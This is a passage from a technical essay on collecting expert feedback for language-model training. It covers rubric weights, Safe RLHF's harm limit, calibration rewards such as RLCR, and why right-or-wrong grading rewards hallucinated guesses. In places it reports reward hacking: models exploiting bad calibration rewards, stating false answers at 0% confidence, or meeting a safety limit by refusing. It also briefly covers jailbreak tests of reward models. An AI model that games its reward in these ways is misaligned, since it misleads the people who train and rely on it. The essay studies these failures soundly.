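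Physicians disagreed more often than average on emergency referrals (25.8%), where errors do the most harm. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A trainer could therefore get more consistent verdicts by giving experts fuller cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the total variation. None of these figures measures whether physicians would agree that an error deserves −10 rather than −5.

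Critics have questioned HealthBench's point values. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for the priorities. Physicians who adapted the test for Japan give examples in *JHealthBench-L* (2026). For a question about cancer screening, two criteria worth +7 each rewarded a list of other screenings and general lifestyle advice, while four criteria in the same rubric penalised straying from the question. Reviewers also questioned the evidence for deducting 7 points when an answer suggests cold treatment for leg cramps.

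OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, checked the benchmark's 1,135 criteria against guidelines, mostly using a language model with manual verification. It found that the guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. Another 150 weren't clinical, and the rest were neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. This is reassuring about the content of the criteria, but a guideline that supports a warning doesn't establish whether the warning is worth 3 points or 10.

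HealthBench scores keep rising. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional at launch, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected on September 22, reports that Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 58.3 on the original HealthBench and 36.6 on a subset of hard conversations. OpenAI believes the original is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models.

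These are OpenAI's results on its own test, adjusted for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so on the Professional version OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's score before this adjustment was 68.2.

### Weights in a sum, or limits

The length problem is a mild effect of adding up points. A more serious one is that many small gains can outweigh a grave error. Suppose the paracetamol rubric also offers a total of 20 points for extras such as explaining what mg/kg means, describing how to use an oral syringe and listing signs of an allergic reaction. A polished version of answer A, still with 3,000 mg, earns all 20 and scores (7 + 3 + 20 − 10) / 40 = 50%. A short answer that tells the parent to get the dose from a pharmacist and to give no more than four doses a day scores 7 / 40, or about 18%.

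A penalty of −100 for the overdose would fix this example, because no collection of small merits could make up for it. But the physician would have to foresee how much other criteria might add, and the same weight has to work in every rubric. A weighted sum also has the advantage that it can rank any two answers and lets the trainer calculate how much improvement on one prompt makes up for a loss on another. Separate rankings of the answers to each prompt provably cannot settle that tradeoff.

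The alternative is to set a limit that no amount of merit can offset, so that an answer recommending a toxic dose fails whatever else it contains. Limits suit errors that an expert would never knowingly accept for the sake of better wording. They don't help a trainer choose between two answers that both stay within them, so the trainer still needs a reward for everything else.

Not every threshold is a limit in this sense. Zheng and colleagues worried that average scores give credit for scattered successes to answers that omit key safety checks. Their benchmark has 30 yes-or-no criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10, roughly the average for answers written by physicians. Credit then rises with each further criterion. The best of 11 models met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9 under this rule. Yet an answer that met 25 criteria and recommended a tenfold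 overdose would get 76% of the credit, because all the criteria count equally. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how severe an error is, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to later work.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early training method built around a limit on harm. Crowd workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They also compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed somewhat more often when asked about the two separately, on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

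The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, $R$. The safety data train a second model, the cost model $C$, whose loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_h) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. Each $s$ is +1 if the workers labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The safety labels thus supply the zero point that a limit needs and that comparisons alone lack.

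Dai and colleagues wanted the highest average reward subject to $C \le 0$ for every answer. Because guaranteeing this for every possible answer is hard with reinforcement learning, they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They then turned the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

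$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and updating $\lambda$, which goes up if the average cost is over the limit and down if it is under. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with reward 5 and cost 3 scores higher than one with reward 2 and cost −1, by 3.5 to 2.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the second answer scores higher, by 3 to 2.

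The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts, many of which were written to provoke such answers. After three rounds of training, it gave harmful answers to 2.45%, and human judges also found its answers more helpful. For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on the penalty for harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged that even the moderate ones did worse than a weight adjusted during training.

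It is less clear that this shows limits are better than weights. In the idealised problem, $\lambda$ settles at some value, and a weighted sum with that value fixed from the start would favour the same policy. The method adds a way to find $\lambda$ during training, so people can choose an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing the weight that produces it.

Averaging also brings back the trade that a limit was meant to forbid. With $d = 0$, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, so the policy passes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that change this limit. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD seems to address the problem more directly. SafeDPO, also covered there, keeps the safety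 limit but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model writes.

A limit can also fail by covering only one kind of harm. Dai and colleagues note that a model that refuses to answer may count as safe. If the cost model never penalizes a missing referral, the policy can satisfy the limit by saying less, which the NOHARM results suggest would be dangerous.

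### Data with grades of harm

The safety labels in Safe RLHF mark answers only as harmful or harmless, so an insult and instructions for making a poison get the same +1. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a sister project, added grades of severity. Annotators working with AI assistance labelled 265,000 answers and sorted the harmful ones into three levels. Minor harm is brief, and an individual recovers without outside help. Moderate harm may be severe for individuals or limited for groups, and needs professionals or a government to respond. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and requires national or international resources.

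A filter trained on the grades assigned the right level 85% of the time but recognised only 64% of the severe cases. The grades didn't reach the policy, because the cost model was still trained on comparisons and the +1 and −1 labels. Some information about severity still seems to reach the policy through the cost model. When people graded answers for safety, their grades tracked the model's scores, presumably because the comparisons had shown which of two harmful answers was worse.

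These levels group harms too broadly for expert advice, at both the bottom and the top of the scale. A tenfold overdose for one child would probably count as moderate, the same level as a limited harm to a whole group. As with translation errors, a trainer can't work out from three ordered levels how many moderate harms equal a severe one.

### Who should set the stakes

Every method so far needs somebody to pick a number. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls this number a "predefined safety threshold", a term that does not specify who defines it.

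Domain experts are the obvious people to judge the stakes, because they know what follows from an error. A parent can't be expected to know that too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and a software company may not know either. But some of the experts' disagreements are about questions their training doesn't settle, such as how much worry is acceptable to prevent one illness. Borgohain and Mariathas list risk tolerance and perceived severity among the reasons OpenAI gave for physicians' disagreement on HealthBench.

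The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, knows who will read the answer and what safeguards could prevent an error from causing harm. A wrong dose is less dangerous in a hospital where a pharmacist checks prescriptions than in an app for parents. Deployers already set stakes by audience. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter thresholds on subjects such as eating disorders to users it believes are under 18. But a company may hear quickly about an answer that caused harm and never hear about an illness its model failed to flag, so it has an incentive to treat the first kind of error as more serious than it is and the second as less serious.

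The cost of a needless referral also varies between patients. Wu and colleagues point out in the NOHARM study that medical decisions depend on patients' preferences and their tolerance for uncertainty. A needless referral might cost 1 for someone who lives near a clinic, which gives the 4.8% threshold derived above, but 5 for someone who would lose two days' wages, which raises the threshold to 20%. At a 10% chance of illness, the same policy should refer the first patient and reassure the second, perhaps with advice on when to come back. Patients may misjudge medical risks, but their preferences also differ, so one figure for everyone will be wrong for some of them.

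The three groups know different things, so they could each estimate a different part of the stakes. For answer C's missing warning, the physician could estimate that 1 in 500 parents who follow the answer will give a harmful overdose. Parents could judge such an overdose to be 5,000 times as bad as a needless call to the pharmacist. The stakes for each parent who follows the answer are then 5,000 / 500 = 10 needless calls. A deployer whose app also has a dose timer might find that the timer prevents half of these overdoses, which would reduce the stakes to 5 calls. If the model later moves to an app without a timer, only the deployer's figure has to change.

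## Calibration: how sure the expert is, and how sure the model should have been

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. A physician who calls 100 verdicts "90% sure" and is right on about 90 of them is well calibrated at that level. In work on language models, calibration gets confused with two related ideas, and answer D shows how the three differ.

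Suppose ten physicians review D, which gives the right dose but calls it certain to suit every child of that weight. One physician's *confidence* that D is unacceptable might be 95%. The ten may also *disagree*, with seven rejecting D and three accepting it because the dose is right. D also expresses complete certainty, which isn't *warranted*.

The physicians' confidence and their disagreement help the trainer decide how much to rely on the feedback. Unwarranted certainty is a fault in the answer itself, and like any other fault it calls for a specific change, which in D's case is to claim less. The physicians' confidence is separate from D's, so all ten could be confident, and agree, that D claims too much.

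### What a 60/40 split can mean

Suppose ten physicians compare two answers and six pick the first. Perhaps all ten are unsure, and each has a 60% chance of picking the first answer. Or perhaps six are certain of the first answer and four are equally certain of the second. The six might work on wards where a nurse measures the dose, while the four might see parents who measure it at home. In either case, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score the first answer 0.41 points higher.

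If all the experts are unsure, the trainer should change the policy only a little, or look for better evidence, such as a guideline or a specialist. If the medical evidence itself is unsettled, the policy should also learn to tell the parent so. If the experts split into two camps that are each certain, more votes won't settle the matter, and teaching the policy to lean slightly towards the first answer would serve the second camp's patients badly. The policy should instead learn to ask who will measure the dose, or to give advice for both situations.

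Votes can also hide uncertainty completely. If all ten physicians are 60% sure that the first answer is better, and each votes for it, the result is 10 to 0.

Asking the same physicians again some weeks later can tell the cases apart. Physicians who pick the first answer with a 60% chance each time will repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while members of settled camps will nearly always repeat theirs. Asking each physician for a probability is quicker, if the probabilities can be trusted.

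Disagreement has several possible sources. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values, and objects to treating all disagreement as measurement error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some people have no preference until they are asked for one, so their choice contains no signal. Physicians may also disagree because the case description left something out, as the HealthBench analysis suggested.

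### "Slightly better" is not "probably better"

Some feedback forms let the expert choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A trainer might convert these into target probabilities of, say, 55%, 75% and 95%, and fit the reward model to those instead of all-or-nothing labels. The Bradley-Terry model seems to justify this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the model assumes people's choices get noisier as the gap in reward shrinks. Under that assumption, an expert comparing two answers that differ only slightly in quality is almost equally likely to choose either one.

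An expert can be certain which answer is better even when the difference is small. A physician comparing answer B, which contains the typo "paracetmol", with a corrected copy is certain that the copy is better, but ticks "slightly better" because the error is tiny. The trainer records 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.20 points. The trainer would record the same 55% for a physician who was torn over whether a feverish child should go to hospital tonight.

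The reward model now predicts that 45% of judges would prefer the misspelling, when none would. The policy should always spell the name correctly, since no reader gains from a misspelling. But if the starting model misspells it half the time, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight β of 1, the best policy under this reward still misspells the name 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 12% of the time. The trainer has mistaken a small difference in quality for low confidence. Asking "how much better?" and "how sure are you?" separately avoids this mistake.

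### Predicting a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model can't represent disagreement among judges, because it gives each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed predicting a range of scores instead. They studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the criterion the judge was applying, or a momentary lapse.

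Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on all users' comparisons learns to prefer answers that leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

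Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer drawn at random. The rule tends to give too little weight to very strong preferences, and it gives annotators a reason to misreport theirs, since a strategic vote can shift the result.

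Distributional preference learning (DPL) comes in two versions. The simpler one predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. From these it calculates the chance that a judge picks answer $a$ over answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As in ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Suppose $a$ leads by 2 points on average. If both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that a judge picks $a$ is 92%. If both are 5, it is 61%. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so its prediction can have two peaks. Neither version is meant to measure uncertainty from having too few labels. The spread should remain however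 much data the trainer collects.

The main experiment used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but the researchers did not give the reward model these labels. They then calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop revealed that the combined data lacked some information, even though the model had no input identifying what was missing.

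The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The table covers models trained on the combined data. "Cautious" means the researchers scored an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
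| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a distribution did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers scored answers by the low end of that distribution. The low end helped because harmful answers to these prompts had scored well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. The test used finished answers, so it doesn't show what a policy trained on these scores would do. In medicine, scoring this way would protect patients when a minority of specialists had spotted a danger, but it would also mark down sound advice that some physicians dislike.

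DPL also can't fully explain a 60/40 split. Its definition of hidden context includes both random human error and settled differences between people, so a wide distribution might mean either. DPL is better at finding answers that need a closer look, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining those answers by hand.

Later work has tried to recover more of the structure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares the distributions its model predicts with repeated human ratings of the same answers. The ratings often formed clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average, and the model predicted several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each person has their own reward function and tries to infer a new person's function from a few of their choices.

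That second approach suits the camps with the nurse and the kitchen spoon, because each is right about its own patients. It would be a bad idea if one camp had misremembered the dose. *Hidden Consensus* warns that even methods that model this variety aren't really plural if they end by picking one acceptable answer as the target.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Answer D's fault was overconfidence, which ordinary grading encourages. Suppose the policy is 30% sure of a dose, and the trainer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Stating the dose as a fact scores 0.3 points on average, while the honest reply, telling the parent to ask a pharmacist, scores 0, so training favours the guess.

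Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and abstaining, still worth 0, becomes the better choice. In general, if an error costs $L$ points and the policy's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. These thresholds have the same form as the threshold for referring a patient, because both decisions are between a risky action and a safe one.

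Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) built a general explanation of hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, on this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first part of their two-part argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

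The second part explains why later training hasn't removed the problem. Developers choose and tune models by their scores on well-known benchmarks. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that never admits ignorance will outscore an otherwise identical model that does. They therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help, and propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence target, such as 75%, along with the matching penalty for errors. (The 2025 text gives that penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

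Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added an experiment to the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They tested four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce hallucination, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

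The experiment shows that whether a remedy looks worthwhile can depend on the grading. It doesn't show that developers would respond to the new grading, or that a model trained under it would hallucinate less. The remedy also changed when errors carried no penalty, because the model then had to pick the better of its two answers.

People who have replied to the argument mostly accept its arithmetic but question how much it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model may invent something because it lacks the knowledge or because guessing is rewarded, and that the 2025 analysis names both causes but includes no experiment to separate them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but what counts as an honest answer differs.

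*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides this one. A mathematical result from 2024 implies that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Human raters also prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgements can reward falsehoods. Regrading the benchmarks would not fix this second problem, which matters most for a trainer who relies on human feedback.

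In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's own language models, says that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the original argument, says in the same article that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might have undesirable side effects. The 2025 text also acknowledges that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" don't reflect how large an error is.

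Some trainers already use error penalties in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. But each penalty fixes one confidence threshold for answering. A model trained to answer above 50% confidence is about right for a pub quiz but too bold for a dosing question. The paper's own method, RLEC, is meant to let one model follow whatever confidence target it receives.

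Experts can also help set the penalty. Kalai and colleagues say that it would ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. It is much more feasible in a single field such as paediatric dosing, where physicians can compare the harm of a wrong dose with the inconvenience of phoning a pharmacist.

### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

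A policy can often be more helpful by answering and saying how sure it is than by simply answering or abstaining. The trainer then needs a way to grade the stated probability. A reward for correctness alone can't do this, because it treats a confident wrong answer the same as a tentative wrong one. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports tests in which a model gave many wrong answers with confidence above 80%.

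A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score,

$$(q - o)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

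$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the policy's stated probability, and it is smallest when $q = p$. For example, if the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking rules are improper. Suppose the trainer used the unsquared distance between $q$ and $o$ as the penalty. At a true chance of 70%, honestly stating 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% would have one of only 0.30, so the policy would learn to exaggerate.

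The Brier score barely penalizes overstating a high probability as certainty, a weakness that matters for answer D. Suppose a 300 mg dose suits 95 out of 100 children who weigh 20 kg. Claiming 100% instead of 95% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025, although the difference matters a good deal to the other five children. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong, which causes trouble in training.

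### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

If the trainer rewarded only a good Brier score, the policy could cheat by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence. The outcome would match the stated probability perfectly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for being right:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the policy reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states its confidence as a number. A right answer with 90% confidence earns a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

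To see why honesty is optimal, take the average over outcomes when the true chance of being right is $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the policy states 60% and 0.20 if it claims certainty. A deliberately false answer earns at most 0.

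The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. If the true chance of a correct answer is 50%, an honest policy would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues show that a proper rule works here if its penalties are bounded.

They tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence to answer. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The "other tasks" are six datasets not used in training.

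| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

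RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, and RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the reward, because asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty without the new reward only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

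A policy that is right 62% of the time could achieve almost no calibration error by saying "62%" after every answer. Its Brier score would be 0.24, not far from RLCR's 0.21. Much of the gain therefore comes from learning the overall accuracy, and a smaller part from telling good answers from bad ones. A parent asking about tonight's dose needs the second ability, because the model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether this particular answer is right. Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

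Later studies have kept the basic idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and draws on the confidence a model expresses both during its reasoning and in its final prediction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares many rewards and finds that models exploit the bad ones. Its experiments counted abstention as a wrong answer, so models learned to abstain under rewards that let them gain from a wrong answer. A logarithmic score worked without being exploited this way once the researchers scaled it down and set a minimum stated confidence of 1 in 202.

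### How well calibrated experts are

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the answer was right. The trainer can look this up for a trivia question, but for advice to a worried parent, the trainer has to rely on the physician's judgment. Suppose the physician gives a probability $c$ that the answer is acceptable, and the trainer uses it in place of the true probability. By the same algebra, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating $q = c$. If physicians say 95% when they are right 80% of the time, the policy will learn to state 95% too.

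Experts are likely to make errors of this kind. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites several studies in which physicians misjudged how often their diagnoses were right. Overconfident physicians may stop considering alternatives too early, and research has linked overconfidence to ordering fewer tests. Underconfident physicians may order unnecessary tests. A trainer would see a similar pattern in feedback, with some experts overstating weak verdicts and others hedging sound ones.

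Feedback seems to help. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 interns at Dutch university hospitals each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, to learn whether each diagnosis was right, or to learn also why the correct diagnosis was correct. All of them then diagnosed 10 more X-rays without feedback. The measure was $R^2$, the share of variation that confidence and accuracy have in common:

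| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | $R^2$ on the last 10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 0.12 |
| Right or wrong, with an explanation | 0.19 |

Explanations nearly quadrupled $R^2$, but even 0.19 is low. The interns also got better at diagnosis, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the interns' confidence estimates had improved or only their accuracy. The test came immediately after the feedback, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts. $R^2$ also misses a constant bias, so interns who always overstated their chances of being right by 20 points could still score 1. Finally, the participants were trainees reading X-rays, and the results may not apply to senior physicians judging a model's prose.

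A trainer can correct the probabilities of poorly calibrated experts by mixing in cases with known answers. If a physician is right about 75 of 100 such cases marked "90% sure", the trainer can read that physician's 90% as roughly 75%, with a standard error of about 4 points. But the known answers have to be reliable. If they are only the majority verdicts of a panel, the trainer is measuring agreement with the panel, and a specialist who is right when the panel is wrong will look overconfident.

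## How to get this information from experts at reasonable cost

Experts spend much of their time on any feedback task reading, so extra questions can cost less than expected. A physician who has read an answer closely enough to judge it already knows most of what they would need to fill in a longer form.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers, and 455 seconds to compare them and also highlight good and bad passages and tick reasons. An hour is therefore enough for 8.6 plain comparisons or 7.9 annotated ones. Each pair of answers collected about 10 highlights and 40 ticks, too many to add in the extra 36 seconds if the annotators had first made the comparison as usual. They probably did some of the comparing while they marked the passages.

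Writing feedback or corrections takes longer than comparing outputs or marking errors. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), experienced annotators needed 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 to write a critique of one and 195.5 to write an ideal summary. Writing the critique took only 7% less time than writing the summary, though the saving would probably be larger for a long answer. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) reports that correcting a translated sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors.

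Naming the kind of error also takes time. In *Error Span Annotation*, translators spent a median of 38 seconds per paragraph when they gave each error a category and a severity, and 29 seconds when they marked only its place and severity. Comparing isn't always faster than rating. Participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* rated a caption in about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and comparing captions wasn't significantly faster. None of these tasks was medical, and a physician who has to look up a guideline will be slower with any form of feedback.

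The table lists eight ways of collecting feedback. The times come from different tasks, so only times for the same task can be compared. A dash means these studies have no figure.

| Protocol | Which of the five things it yields | Time | Agreement | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | None directly | 61.5 s for two summaries, 419 s for two long answers | 63% to 77%; kappa 0.47 on long answers | The chosen answer may still be dangerous |
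| Graded choice ("slightly better") | Magnitude, stakes and confidence, mixed together | – | – | The trainer reads a small difference as doubt |
| Rating | Magnitude, if the scale names one quality | About 10 s for a caption | Alpha 0.23 for translations, against 0.24 for comparisons | Experts use the scale differently |
| Marking spans | Category and place; magnitude if it asks for severity | 29 to 38 s per paragraph | 83% to 92% on sentences or parts of them, negligible on exact passages | The list lacks the right label |
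| Critique | Any of the five that the expert mentions | 182.5 s for a summary | – | Vague wording |
| Edit | Direction, and magnitude for numbers | Five times as long as marking | – | A wrong fix |
| Rubric | Category, direction and, through points, stakes | – | 55% to 75% on whether an answer meets a criterion | Nobody foresaw the error |
| Demonstration | Direction, by implication | 195.5 s for a summary | Doesn't apply, as good answers differ | The policy's own error goes unmentioned |

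Casper and colleagues collected the 63% to 77% range from three earlier studies. They also describe some failures that are not in the table. Ratings shift with the order in which people see the answers, and the quality of a correction depends on the skill of the person making it. Comparisons can also undervalue a benefit that judges often overlook. If one option is always worth 1, and another is worth 10 but judges recognise this only 40% of the time, the first wins 60% of comparisons.

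No kind of feedback in the table reliably provides all five things. A critique could contain them all, but a physician who writes "the dose is ten times too high" may not think to say how sure they are.

### What bits measure, and what they miss

Information theory lets us compare these forms by how much information a reply can carry. A reply picked from $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so a binary label carries at most 1 bit. A form with 6 error categories, 4 severities, 3 levels of stakes and 4 levels of confidence allows 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 288 different replies, or up to about 8.2 bits.

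It would be a mistake to conclude that one completed form is worth eight comparisons. The figure of 8.2 bits is a ceiling that the form reaches only if all 288 replies are equally common. In general, a question with reply probabilities $p_i$ carries

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits on average, which is less when some replies are much more common than others. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) counts 512 major errors per 1,000 items in Chinese-English translations and 202 in English-German. If each item has one error, asking whether it is major carries almost a full bit for Chinese-English, but only 0.73 bits for English-German.

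An expert's answers can also overlap. Suppose half the errors are wrong doses and half are misspellings, and that 90% of the wrong doses are high-stakes and 90% of the misspellings are low-stakes. An answer about the stakes then gives the trainer 1 bit of information if they don't know the category of the error, but only 0.47 bits if they do.

Noise takes away more. If there is a right choice between two answers and an expert picks it with probability $a$, the choice carries

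$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about which answer is better. Two experts with independent errors and the same accuracy will agree $a^2 + (1-a)^2$ of the time. Agreement of 63% to 77% then implies an accuracy of 76% to 87%, and a typical comparison carries between 0.2 and 0.4 bits. Every question on a longer form loses information in the same way, possibly more of it, since people agree less about exact passages than about which answer is better.

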